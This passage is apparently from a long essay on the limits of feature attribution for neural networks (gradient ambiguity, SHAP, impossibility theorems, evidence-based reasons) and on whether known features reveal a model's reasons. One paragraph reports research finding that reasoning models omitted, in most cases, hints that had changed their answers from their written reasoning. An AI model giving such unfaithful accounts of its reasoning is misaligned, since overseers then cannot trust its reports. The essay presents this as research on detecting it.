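Adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. But it changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a single score's gradient can be changed arbitrarily without affecting any prediction.

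Take the small network at (2, 1), with h1 + h2 as the score for "cat" and h1 − h2 as the score for "dog". The scores are 6 and 0, which makes the probability of "cat" about 99.75%. Now subtract 3·x1 from both:

| Gradient at (2, 1) | "cat" | "dog" | "cat" minus "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| original scores | (3, 0) | (−1, 2) | (4, −2) |
| after subtracting 3·x1 | (0, 0) | (−4, 2) | (4, −2) |

The probability of "cat" is still 99.75%, but its heat map is now blank. The gradient of the difference has not changed, because g cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The gradient of the log-probability also escapes the problem, since it is a weighted average of such differences (∇ stands for the gradient):

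∇ log p_i = Σ_j p_j · (∇f_i − ∇f_j)

When a network is nearly certain, this average is tiny, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate it. In the example, the average is about (0.010, −0.005). The gradient of a score difference doesn't shrink like this, but it depends on which class is chosen for comparison. The explanation for why the network chose "cat" over "dog" may differ from the explanation for why it chose "cat" over "airliner".

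These remedies work only while the probabilities stay exactly the same. Adding a fine ripple, ε·sin(m·x), changes the training loss by at most ε but can change its gradient by m·ε for each input. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the gradient can change by 10.

Cross-entropy training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly favor any particular form of g. Yet the gradients of ordinary classifiers often highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of its class. If so, the gradient shows which changes would make the network score a photograph as a more typical cat, and these may differ from the changes that would distinguish it from a dog.

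They tested this by training networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that brought this implied measure closer to the distribution of real images. Accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%, but the gradients became better at identifying pixels that the networks could do without. They were even better than the standard network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the standard network could do without. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also means that a heat map can do well in a deletion test on a network it didn't come from. Deletion tests that track a raw class score have another problem, because deleting pixels may also change g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

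### SHAP and the guessing theorem

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players, and each one's contribution is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, over all the orders in which they could join. For p features,

φ_j = Σ_S |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

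where the sum covers every set S of features that excludes j. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have values drawn from a baseline distribution.

For the small network at (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 4), SHAP averages the contributions from the two possible feature orders, (2, 0) and (5, −3), to get (3.5, −1.5). Integrated Gradients gave (3.71, −1.71). The number of feature sets in SHAP's sum doubles with every added feature, so software has to approximate the sum for larger inputs.

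A second version of SHAP draws the missing values from inputs consistent with the known ones. In the sensor example, suppose s and n follow the same distribution and average zero. The first version gives (8, −5). In the second, when only x1 = 8 is known, the expected signal is half of x1, so the expected output is 4. Adding x2 lowers the expected output to 3. Averaging over both orders of adding the inputs gives (3.5, −0.5), so the suppressor's score is much smaller but not zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the scores should describe the model or the data.

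Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether scores like these show how the output would respond to a change in one feature. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the contributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline distribution.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the same contribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

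SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions. To state the theorem, fix an input x, a feature j, a baseline distribution and a distance δ. Then choose any two behaviours, g0 and g1, for the output as feature j varies between x_j − δ and x_j + δ. For example, the output might rise in g0 and fall in g1. There are two assumptions:

1. Feature j can take values in an interval that extends beyond this range, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to the part of the interval outside the range.
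2. For each of the two behaviours, the class of possible models includes every function that follows it within the range and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside.

Anyone who has to decide between g0 and g1 from the attribution alone then faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability, across all g0 models, of correctly accepting g0. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across all g1 models, of correctly rejecting g0. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

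The proof works by adjusting the model far from the input. With one feature t, completeness fixes the contribution as the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Someone can choose any behaviour near the input and then bend the function elsewhere until the contribution has any desired value. Here are three tiny ReLU networks at t = 1, with the baseline 0:

| Network | Contribution of t | Effect of raising t slightly |
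|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t) | 1 | output rises |
| 2·ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 0.5) | 1 | no change |
| 3·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 0.5) | 1 | output falls |

An attribution method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline. Suppose three models with a single input t all output 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. Every complete method gives t a contribution of 1 in all three, even if increasing t beyond 1 raises the output of one model and lowers that of another. A bank customer who learned that income contributed +1 to a loan score therefore could not infer that a higher income would raise the score.

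The theorem describes the worst case, and a typical trained network might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They considered models of the form a·t² − t, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a baseline that averages zero and has a mean square between ½ and 1. Under these conditions, the contribution at t = 1 has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time.

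They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well attribution methods could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tables. No method did much better than guessing on images, but the features were single pixels, so this result doesn't show how well a map identifies a larger region.

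The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and doesn't depend on distant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change in one feature, the gradient can always distinguish models that respond from models that barely respond. All of these methods give the right answer for a linear model.

For larger changes, they recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature within a distance δ, one can try k random values of that feature. A model that doesn't respond will never raise a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, the probability of detecting a response of size ε is, by their formula,

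1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))^k

For a single feature with L = 1, about ten runs are usually enough to find a 1% change in output within a 5% change in the feature. For ten pixels of a watermark that may vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Heat maps therefore remain useful for deciding what to test, as they were with the source tags.

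*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, where one group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores fail. It proposes scoring the group as a whole. In the sensor example, a score of 3 for x1 and x2 together would avoid the misleading −5 but would not show how the model uses either sensor.

### Where the usual axioms lead

Designers of attribution methods often justify them with axioms, properties that any reasonable method should have. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that three popular axioms leave little freedom when a model is nearly linear. The axioms are completeness with a fixed baseline x′, zero attribution for any feature that never affects the output, and additivity, meaning that the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

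The argument begins by approximating a smooth model f around any point x₀ with a linear function, leaving a remainder R. Each term of the linear function depends on one feature only. The first two axioms therefore give that feature the whole change in its term, which is the slope times x_j − x′_j. Adding the terms gives

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. If x₀ is the input itself and the baseline is zero, the first part is gradient times input.

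To limit the second part, Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume that every input lies between 0 and 1 and that a small change in the model's outputs can cause only a proportionally small change in the attribution. The length of φ(x, R) is then at most

L · d · M / 2

where L is the constant of proportionality, d the number of features and M the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so every method that satisfies these conditions gives the same answer for it. This generalises earlier findings about particular methods, such as the proof in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that one version of DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule of LRP amount to modified gradients.

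Integrated Gradients doesn't meet the last assumption, because a fine ripple in the model's function can greatly change the attribution scores while barely changing the model's outputs. A similar bound still applies, because limited curvature also limits how much the gradient can vary along the path.

The theorem guarantees that these methods are close to gradient times input only when the bound is small. Photographs have so many features that the bound is useful only if the curvature is extremely small. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing them slightly, but the curvature at the switching points grows without limit as the smoothing decreases. In the small network at (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 4), the gradient times the change in input is (6, 0), far from SHAP's (3.5, −1.5), because h2 switches on along the way. The theorem explains why these methods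 often produce similar maps, but it doesn't show that they share every fault of gradient times input.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by keeping only additivity. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, choose an attribution for those, and build up other models as sums of boxes. Different choices for the boxes reproduce several existing methods. With their simplest choice and two features, the score of x1 is the average output when x1 keeps its value and x2 ranges from 0 to 1:

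φ_1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy

For the small network at (1, 1), this gives 3 for x1 and 1.75 for x2. The scores no longer add up to the output, which is 3, and x2 gets a substantial score even though small changes in x2 have no effect at that point. The 1.75 is the average output over all inputs with x2 = 1 and x1 between 0 and 1, so it describes what tends to happen when x2 is 1, not what x2 contributed to this output.

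## Whether knowing the features means knowing the model's reasons

Suppose a method avoided all these limits and listed exactly the features that a network relied on for one photograph. The list would give the causes of the decision. Calling it a rational understanding would claim more, because people who ask for a model's reasons usually also want to know whether those reasons were good.

### What advocates of reverse reading promise

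Claims about what running a network backwards achieves vary in strength. *Reversing a Neural Network*, a blog post about feature visualisation, says the resulting images let us probe what a network focuses on. Educative's lesson *Inside the Mind of a Neural Network* presents backward queries as a way to visualise what a trained model "has understood from data", which credits the model with the understanding. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, an Oxford thesis, Fong writes that new methods "enable us to scientifically understand" the networks' behaviour and inner workings. One of these methods finds combinations of neurons that encode a concept.

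Chapman (2025) argues that people can understand image classifiers at the level of the algorithm they run. Chapman finds that this algorithm consists of a vast number of simple, shallow pattern checks running in parallel. The claim is about understanding the mechanism and doesn't suggest that the mechanism has good grounds for its answers. Another chapter in the same audiobook series, Fluidity's *Do AI As Engineering Instead* (2024), holds that current AI practice lacks a basis in scientific understanding. *On Optimism for Interpretability* is a forecast by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and believes it can engineer leading AI systems that people can understand.

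Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist quoted in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable*, sets a much stricter standard. He says that for a network with 60 million weights, you would need some understanding of those 60 million numbers. No list of features would meet that standard, but it seems too strict for many purposes. If a chess program looks only three moves ahead, an opponent who knows this can prepare a threat that takes four moves, without reading any of the program's code.

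### Predicting, changing and judging

Rational understanding of a model combines the abilities to predict what it will do, know what would change its decision, and judge whether its grounds were good. Someone can have some of these abilities without the others. The Fisher vector classifier that recognised horses by a source tag shows how much knowing one feature helps with each.

Knowing about the tag lets us predict that the classifier will tend to call a tagged picture a horse, even if it shows a sports car. But most of the horse pictures had no tag, and the classifier did well on horses overall, so it must have used other features too. Knowing about the tag doesn't help us predict its answers for untagged pictures. And we could have predicted from the test score alone, without seeing a heat map, that the classifier would do well on similar photographs.

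Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that adding or removing the tag could change the decision. An engineer could use this finding by cropping the corner of every picture before classifying it. But the engineer still wouldn't know what a new classifier would learn from the cropped pictures, and it might learn another shortcut.

We know the copyright tag is a bad reason to call something a horse because we know what copyright marks are and how they get onto photographs. Neither the heat map nor the edits show this. Whether the tag is a bad reason also depends on what the classifier is used for. It may be excellent evidence for sorting more pictures from the same source, but it is worthless for recognising horses anywhere else. The classifier, its features and its responses to edits would be identical in both cases.

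### Can people predict a model from its heat maps?

Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured how well people understood a classifier by how well they could predict its labels. About 1,150 people took part online. Those given heat maps studied them alongside images and the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for new images shown without heat maps. To do better than people who had studied without heat maps, they had to learn something from the maps that applied to other images.

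The heat maps helped people when a classifier used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, and when the task was to sort leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. None of the methods helped when the task concerned the mistakes of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Knowing where the evidence is may be enough if the network relies on the snow behind the animal, but not if two classes differ in a detail of the same body part. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness poorly predicted which maps would help people.

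*HIVE*, a study by Kim and colleagues (2022) with nearly 1,000 participants, tested whether explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. It tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and networks that justify a label by comparing parts of the image with stored examples. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they used the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

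People can therefore feel that they understand a decision when they can't tell whether it was correct. This is a particular danger when the model uses a shortcut that overlaps the object. The source tag looked suspicious because it was in a corner, far from the horse, but a shortcut in the texture of the horse's coat would have produced a heat map that most people would accept.

### From causes to reasons

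Every feature a model relies on is a cause of its output. We ordinarily distinguish causes from reasons, since a blow to the head might cause someone to believe it is Tuesday without giving them any reason to believe it. The imperceptible changes that made a network label a dog and a cat "airliner" likewise seem to have caused that label without being a reason for it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that many gradient-based methods only approximate the causes, sometimes poorly. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calculates causal effects directly. It treats the network as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which each is computed from others, and calculates the average effect on the output of setting one input to a chosen value. Suppose that in the small network x1 is equally likely to be 1 or 2. If we set x2 to 0, the output is 3 or 6, averaging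 4.5. If we set x2 to 3, the output is 4 or 6, averaging 5. So raising x2 from 0 to 3 has an average effect of 0.5, although the effect is 1 when x1 is 1 and zero when x1 is 2. The average describes the network's general behaviour and would mislead someone asking about a single decision.

Whether a cause counts as a reason depends on what "reason" means. The word can mean a part of the input that guarantees the answer, evidence that makes a proposition more likely, or a consideration that an agent acts on.

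### A part of the input that guarantees the answer

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of explanation methods for logic-based systems and machine learning, describes explanations that consist of a minimal part of the input that guarantees the output. The output would be the same whatever values the rest of the input had, but leaving out anything from that part would remove the guarantee.

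Suppose the small network labels an input "cat" whenever f is at least 5. At (2, 1), x1 = 2 is sufficient for "cat", because with x1 fixed at 2, f is 6 for every x2 from −2 to 4 and higher outside that range. But x2 = 1 is not sufficient, since f is only 1 at (0, 1). So x1 alone is the reason for "cat" in this sense.

The input (1, 5) also scores 6, but here x1 = 1 is not sufficient, since (1, 0) scores 3. Whether x2 = 5 is sufficient depends on which inputs are possible. If x1 can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, then x2 = 5 is sufficient because the score is always at least 5. If x1 can be negative, both values are needed to guarantee the answer, since (−5, 5) scores 0.

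A sufficient part of the input guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. No heat map can guarantee this, and a sufficient part doesn't need a baseline. Proving that a part is sufficient is hard. If 100 features lie outside it and each can take two values, there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill them in. Software can rule out many of these at once, but large image networks remain hard to check.

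Showing that a feature is sufficient for a label also doesn't show that the classifier relies on it. Suppose a picture contains both the tag and a rider, and either alone would make the classifier call it a horse. Removing just one leaves the label unchanged, so a test that deletes one feature at a time would find no reliance on either. In the real horse picture that Lapuschkin and colleagues edited, the tag was necessary, because the label changed without it. Adding the tag to a picture of one car gave some evidence that the tag was also sufficient, but proving that would require trying it on every possible picture.

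A sufficient part of the input may also make no sense to people. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies* (2021), Carter and colleagues found that classifiers of small photographs could stay confident and accurate when given only 5% of the pixels, scattered in seemingly meaningless patterns. The researchers blanked out the other pixels rather than trying every value they could take, so these parts were sufficient only in a weaker sense. New networks could learn the task from such fragments, so the patterns did predict the labels in that dataset. Someone shown the fragments would know which pixels were enough for the answer but still not see why the answer was a good one.

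### Evidence that supports a proposition

Black clouds are a reason to believe it will rain because they make rain more likely. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) applies this idea to single neurons. It uses Leitgeb's mathematical theory of reasons, in which reasons add up much as physical forces do, so a strong reason against a belief can outweigh a weaker one for it.

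Their method begins with a sample of situations, such as 1,024 labelled images. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true. A neuron's reasons vector lists its activity in every situation. To calculate how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, we multiply the probability of each situation by e raised to the neuron's activity there, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compare the odds of the proposition before and after:

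strength = ½ · ln(odds after / odds before)

A neuron with a positive strength supports the proposition, and one with a negative strength counts against it. One neuron in the tests supported "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 2.36, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 112. Adding the vectors of several neurons gives the interpretation of the group.

Consider a neuron that detects source tags, and a sample of four equally likely pictures:

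| Picture | Neuron's activity | Weight, e^activity |
|---|---|---|
| horse with tag | 2 | 7.39 |
| horse without tag | 0 | 1 |
| first car | 0 | 1 |
| second car | 0 | 1 |

The odds of "horse" start at 1 and rise to 8.39/2, or about 4.2, so the neuron supports "horse" with a strength of about 0.72. It supports "the picture has a tag" more strongly, at exactly 1. A neuron can support several propositions at once, so the method also works for neurons that have no single meaning.

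If we add a tag to the second car, the neuron's activity there also becomes 2. The two sides then balance, and the neuron's support for "horse" drops to zero, even though the network hasn't changed. How good a reason the neuron provides depends on how tags and horses go together in the sample, so the sample has to represent the situations that matter to us. A benchmark in which only horses have tags would make the neuron look like a good reason.

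The calculation also ignores what happens to the neuron's activity next, so a neuron with no connection to the output could support "horse" just as strongly. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore tested whether changing neurons' activity changed the network's answers. They trained LeNet, a classic digit classifier, to over 99% accuracy. For images of each digit, they chose the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit and replaced each activity a with m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average. The network's answer then changed every time for all digits except 1. Making it choose a particular wrong digit was harder. When they changed the 20 neurons that most supported the target digit to m − 5a, it worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

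They also tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on film reviews. They used the 25 most positive and 25 most negative sentences in a sample to find the neurons that most supported the answers "positive" and "negative". For each answer, they then reversed the five strongest supporting neurons in the last layer and set the five that counted most against it to their average values. This turned 97.9% of correct "positive" answers into "negative", and 98.6% of correct "negative" answers into "positive".

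These results show that the chosen neurons affect the answers. But the changes were large, and making equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the effect depended on which neurons were changed. The language model test also used the last layer, where activity feeds almost directly into the scores for the next word, so it reveals little about how the model classified a review as positive.

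Hornischer and Leitgeb also wanted the network's reasons to match the structure of the world. They checked whether images that LeNet's hidden layer represented similarly had the same label, and found that the images formed clear groups by digit. However, a classifier that relied on tags could pass a similar test on a benchmark where the tags and labels agree.

In the most unusual experiment, the researchers used the strengths in training, adding a term to the objective that rewards each output neuron for strongly supporting its own label. The resulting network was as accurate as an ordinary one and harder to fool. Under a standard attack that adds misleading noise, it was 78.6% accurate at one noise level, compared with 69.9% for the ordinary network, and 44.6% accurate at a higher level, compared with 27.1%. This is evidence against the view, which Nautilus reports from a conference of the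 US defence research agency DARPA, that people must give up accuracy to get interpretability. But being harder to fool doesn't make a network easier to understand, and the researchers call for tests on bigger models and harder tasks.

Evidence is the easiest of the three kinds of reason for a recovered feature to supply. If a feature is linked to what the label means, and the network uses that feature, then the network has used evidence. Whether the link holds outside the sample depends on facts about the world.

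### A consideration for which an agent acts

When we ask for a person's reasons, we are usually asking what they wanted and believed. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) analyses a reason for acting as an attitude in favour of some kind of action, such as a desire, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that the switch will turn it on. If the light also alerts a burglar outside, they did that too, but it was not part of their reason.

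A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Someone may want to get fit, and know that cycling would help, but cycle to work only because the car has broken down. Davidson argued that the reason a person acts for is the desire and belief that caused the action. On his account, reasons are causes that also show why the action seemed worth doing to the person who did it.

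Reverse-reading methods can help with the causal part by showing that the tag, and not the horse's legs, caused the label. But the classifier has nothing that plays the part of a desire for correct labels. Its developers had that desire, which explains why they chose the training procedure that produced these weights. So the tag is a cause of the label and, within the benchmark, evidence for it, but it is hard to describe the tag as the consideration the classifier acted on.

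Agents are better candidates for having reasons. When Bush and colleagues changed the route represented inside their Sokoban agent, it usually followed the new one. Davidson described a problem that applies to such experiments. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves the climber that he loosens his grip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but they weren't his reason for letting go. Showing that an internal state causes a behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is the agent's reason. The state must cause the behaviour in the right way, for instance by guiding the agent along the particular route it represents. The Sokoban agent mostly met this condition, although random changes sometimes redirected it too.

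Some philosophers would say that no such experiment can show that a network has reasons. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson argued that only a creature with language can have beliefs, because a believer has to grasp that a belief could be false. An image classifier can make mistakes, but it doesn't understand that it can be wrong, and being right makes no difference to it. According to this objection, talk of the classifier's reasons is figurative, like saying that water wants to flow downhill.

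The best reply is that we can describe much of what matters about beliefs without appealing to language or self-awareness. Daniel Dennett argued that if treating a system as having beliefs and desires reliably predicts its behaviour, and simpler descriptions do worse, then there is no further fact about whether it has them. Hornischer and Leitgeb assume even less, because evidence can support a proposition without anyone having desires. They also cite David Chalmers, who proposes that researchers look for the propositions that describe an AI system's goals and its models of the world. He acknowledges that no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet.

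Language models can state reasons, which weakens the objection from language, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Leaving out the hint resembles the cyclist's claim that the ride was for the exercise. Identifying the internal features that changed the answer would help expose such cases, even if we never settle whether the model has reasons in Davidson's sense.

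### Following the network's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal mechanism already contains an implicit explanation of each answer, which researchers can extract. That explanation gives us a reason to believe or doubt the answer, so we don't have to treat the network as an oracle and rely on its past record.

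An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For the small network, "the output is three times x1" is behaviourally faithful wherever both hidden units are on, including at (2, 1), but it is not explanatorily faithful because it leaves out the two cancelling effects of x2. At (1, 3), where the second hidden unit is off, it predicts 3, but the output is 4. An explanation that followed the network's steps would have predicted 4.

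In their view, an explanation in this field is valid if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, and not the surrounding software, such as prompts and tools.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that are really there, and not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the causes from input to output without a gap.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible result would prove it wrong.

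The claim that the classifier relies on the tag is about the model, refers to something real, and could have proved false when Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. But it leaves out how the tag led to the label. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku describe more of the mechanism, although their error nodes and fixed attention weights also leave gaps.

Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a model's internal activity represents a property only if the activity contains information about the property, the model uses that information, and the activity can misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes only the first condition. Under the third, inserting activity from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it should make the model process the second input as if it had the property.

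One objection is that the full list of weights and calculations would match the network's steps perfectly but explain nothing to anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that an explanation must also compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. How much detail it should keep depends on its purpose, since guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than steering it roughly. It also depends on the concepts people bring. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder, for instance, already assumes that features are rarely active and correspond to directions in the network's activity. The four conditions therefore determine which explanations qualify but not which is best, a question Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to later work.

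Another objection is that there may be no tidy explanation to find. *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* describes a search for the circuits behind refusals in the small model Gemma-2b that found little of interest, and concludes that model internals are messy "in ways we can't simply explain". *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* describes an argument by the researcher Lee Sharkey that the field treats "feature" as a fundamental term but can't define it adequately. Sharkey proposes taking mechanisms as the basic unit instead. If Sharkey is right, knowing a model's features is not a well-defined goal, let alone enough for knowing its reasons.

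Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strongest reply is that if a network generalises well to new data, it must have captured some of the world's regularities, and these must be somewhere in its computations. This doesn't apply to answers the network has merely memorised. The argument is a good reason to think there is something to find, and one failed search in one small model does little to weaken it, but it doesn't show that people could understand what they found.

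Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the claim that, given enough time and good explanations, people can understand everything important about how neural networks behave (the strong version) or most of it (the weak version). They present this as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it. It would be false if networks depended on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no explanation could translate into human terms. Image networks suggest how this might happen. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these networks use patterns that people can't see but that help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Such a pattern would give the network good evidence for a label, and we might be able to measure its reliability without understanding what it was.

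Even a complete explanation of a network might not explain the product people use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that tools, repeated sampling and teams of agents can produce behaviour that doesn't obviously follow from one model's internals.

### Understanding the horse or understanding the classifier

The philosopher Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that an opaque model can still help us understand the world. In Sullivan's view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what we want to understand.

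Sullivan's first example is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The coins end up segregated. The model shows how mild individual preferences could divide a city, and people can understand this without knowing how a computer version was programmed. But the model can't explain why a real city is segregated without evidence that such preferences influence where people move.

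Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. The second recognises skin cancer from photographs of moles. The third guesses from photographs on dating sites whether someone is gay, and scored 91% for men and 83% for women when given five pictures of each person. Sullivan argues that we learn most from the skin cancer network, because doctors already have extensive evidence linking the appearance of a mole to cancer. The medical records network shows that prediction is possible, but not why people fall ill. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications, apparently because it partly tracked which tests doctors had ordered. The third network supports no conclusion about the origins of sexual orientation. Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity must explain why we learn more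 from one network than from another.

Sullivan's view is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's because it answers a different question. They want to understand the network, whereas Sullivan wants to use a model to understand disease or segregation. Sullivan agrees that opacity can prevent us from understanding how a model works.

The two questions are harder to separate when a model uses a shortcut. Even overwhelming evidence that horses have a distinctive appearance doesn't connect the Fisher vector classifier to horses, because the classifier was using the tag in the tagged pictures. Similarly, if the skin cancer network had learned to look for the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles, medical knowledge about the appearance of moles wouldn't connect the network to skin cancer. To know which evidence would establish the link, we need some idea of which features the model uses.

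Sullivan reasonably replies that this requires only a rough idea of how the model works. Saliency maps can show whether a classifier relies on the animal or on the snow behind it, and Sullivan considers this enough to make understanding possible, even though the maps are approximate and leave most of the mechanism hidden. The reply is persuasive where a shortcut is visible and occupies its own part of the image, but less so for shortcuts like the blurred background that Adebayo and colleagues planted, which saliency maps were worse at revealing.

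The dating-site network shows how the two kinds of knowledge work together. Its developers presented it as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. They also noted that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and profile-picture conventions. Prenatal hormones don't determine how people pose for a photograph, so identifying these features helped show that the accuracy figures were poor evidence for the theory.
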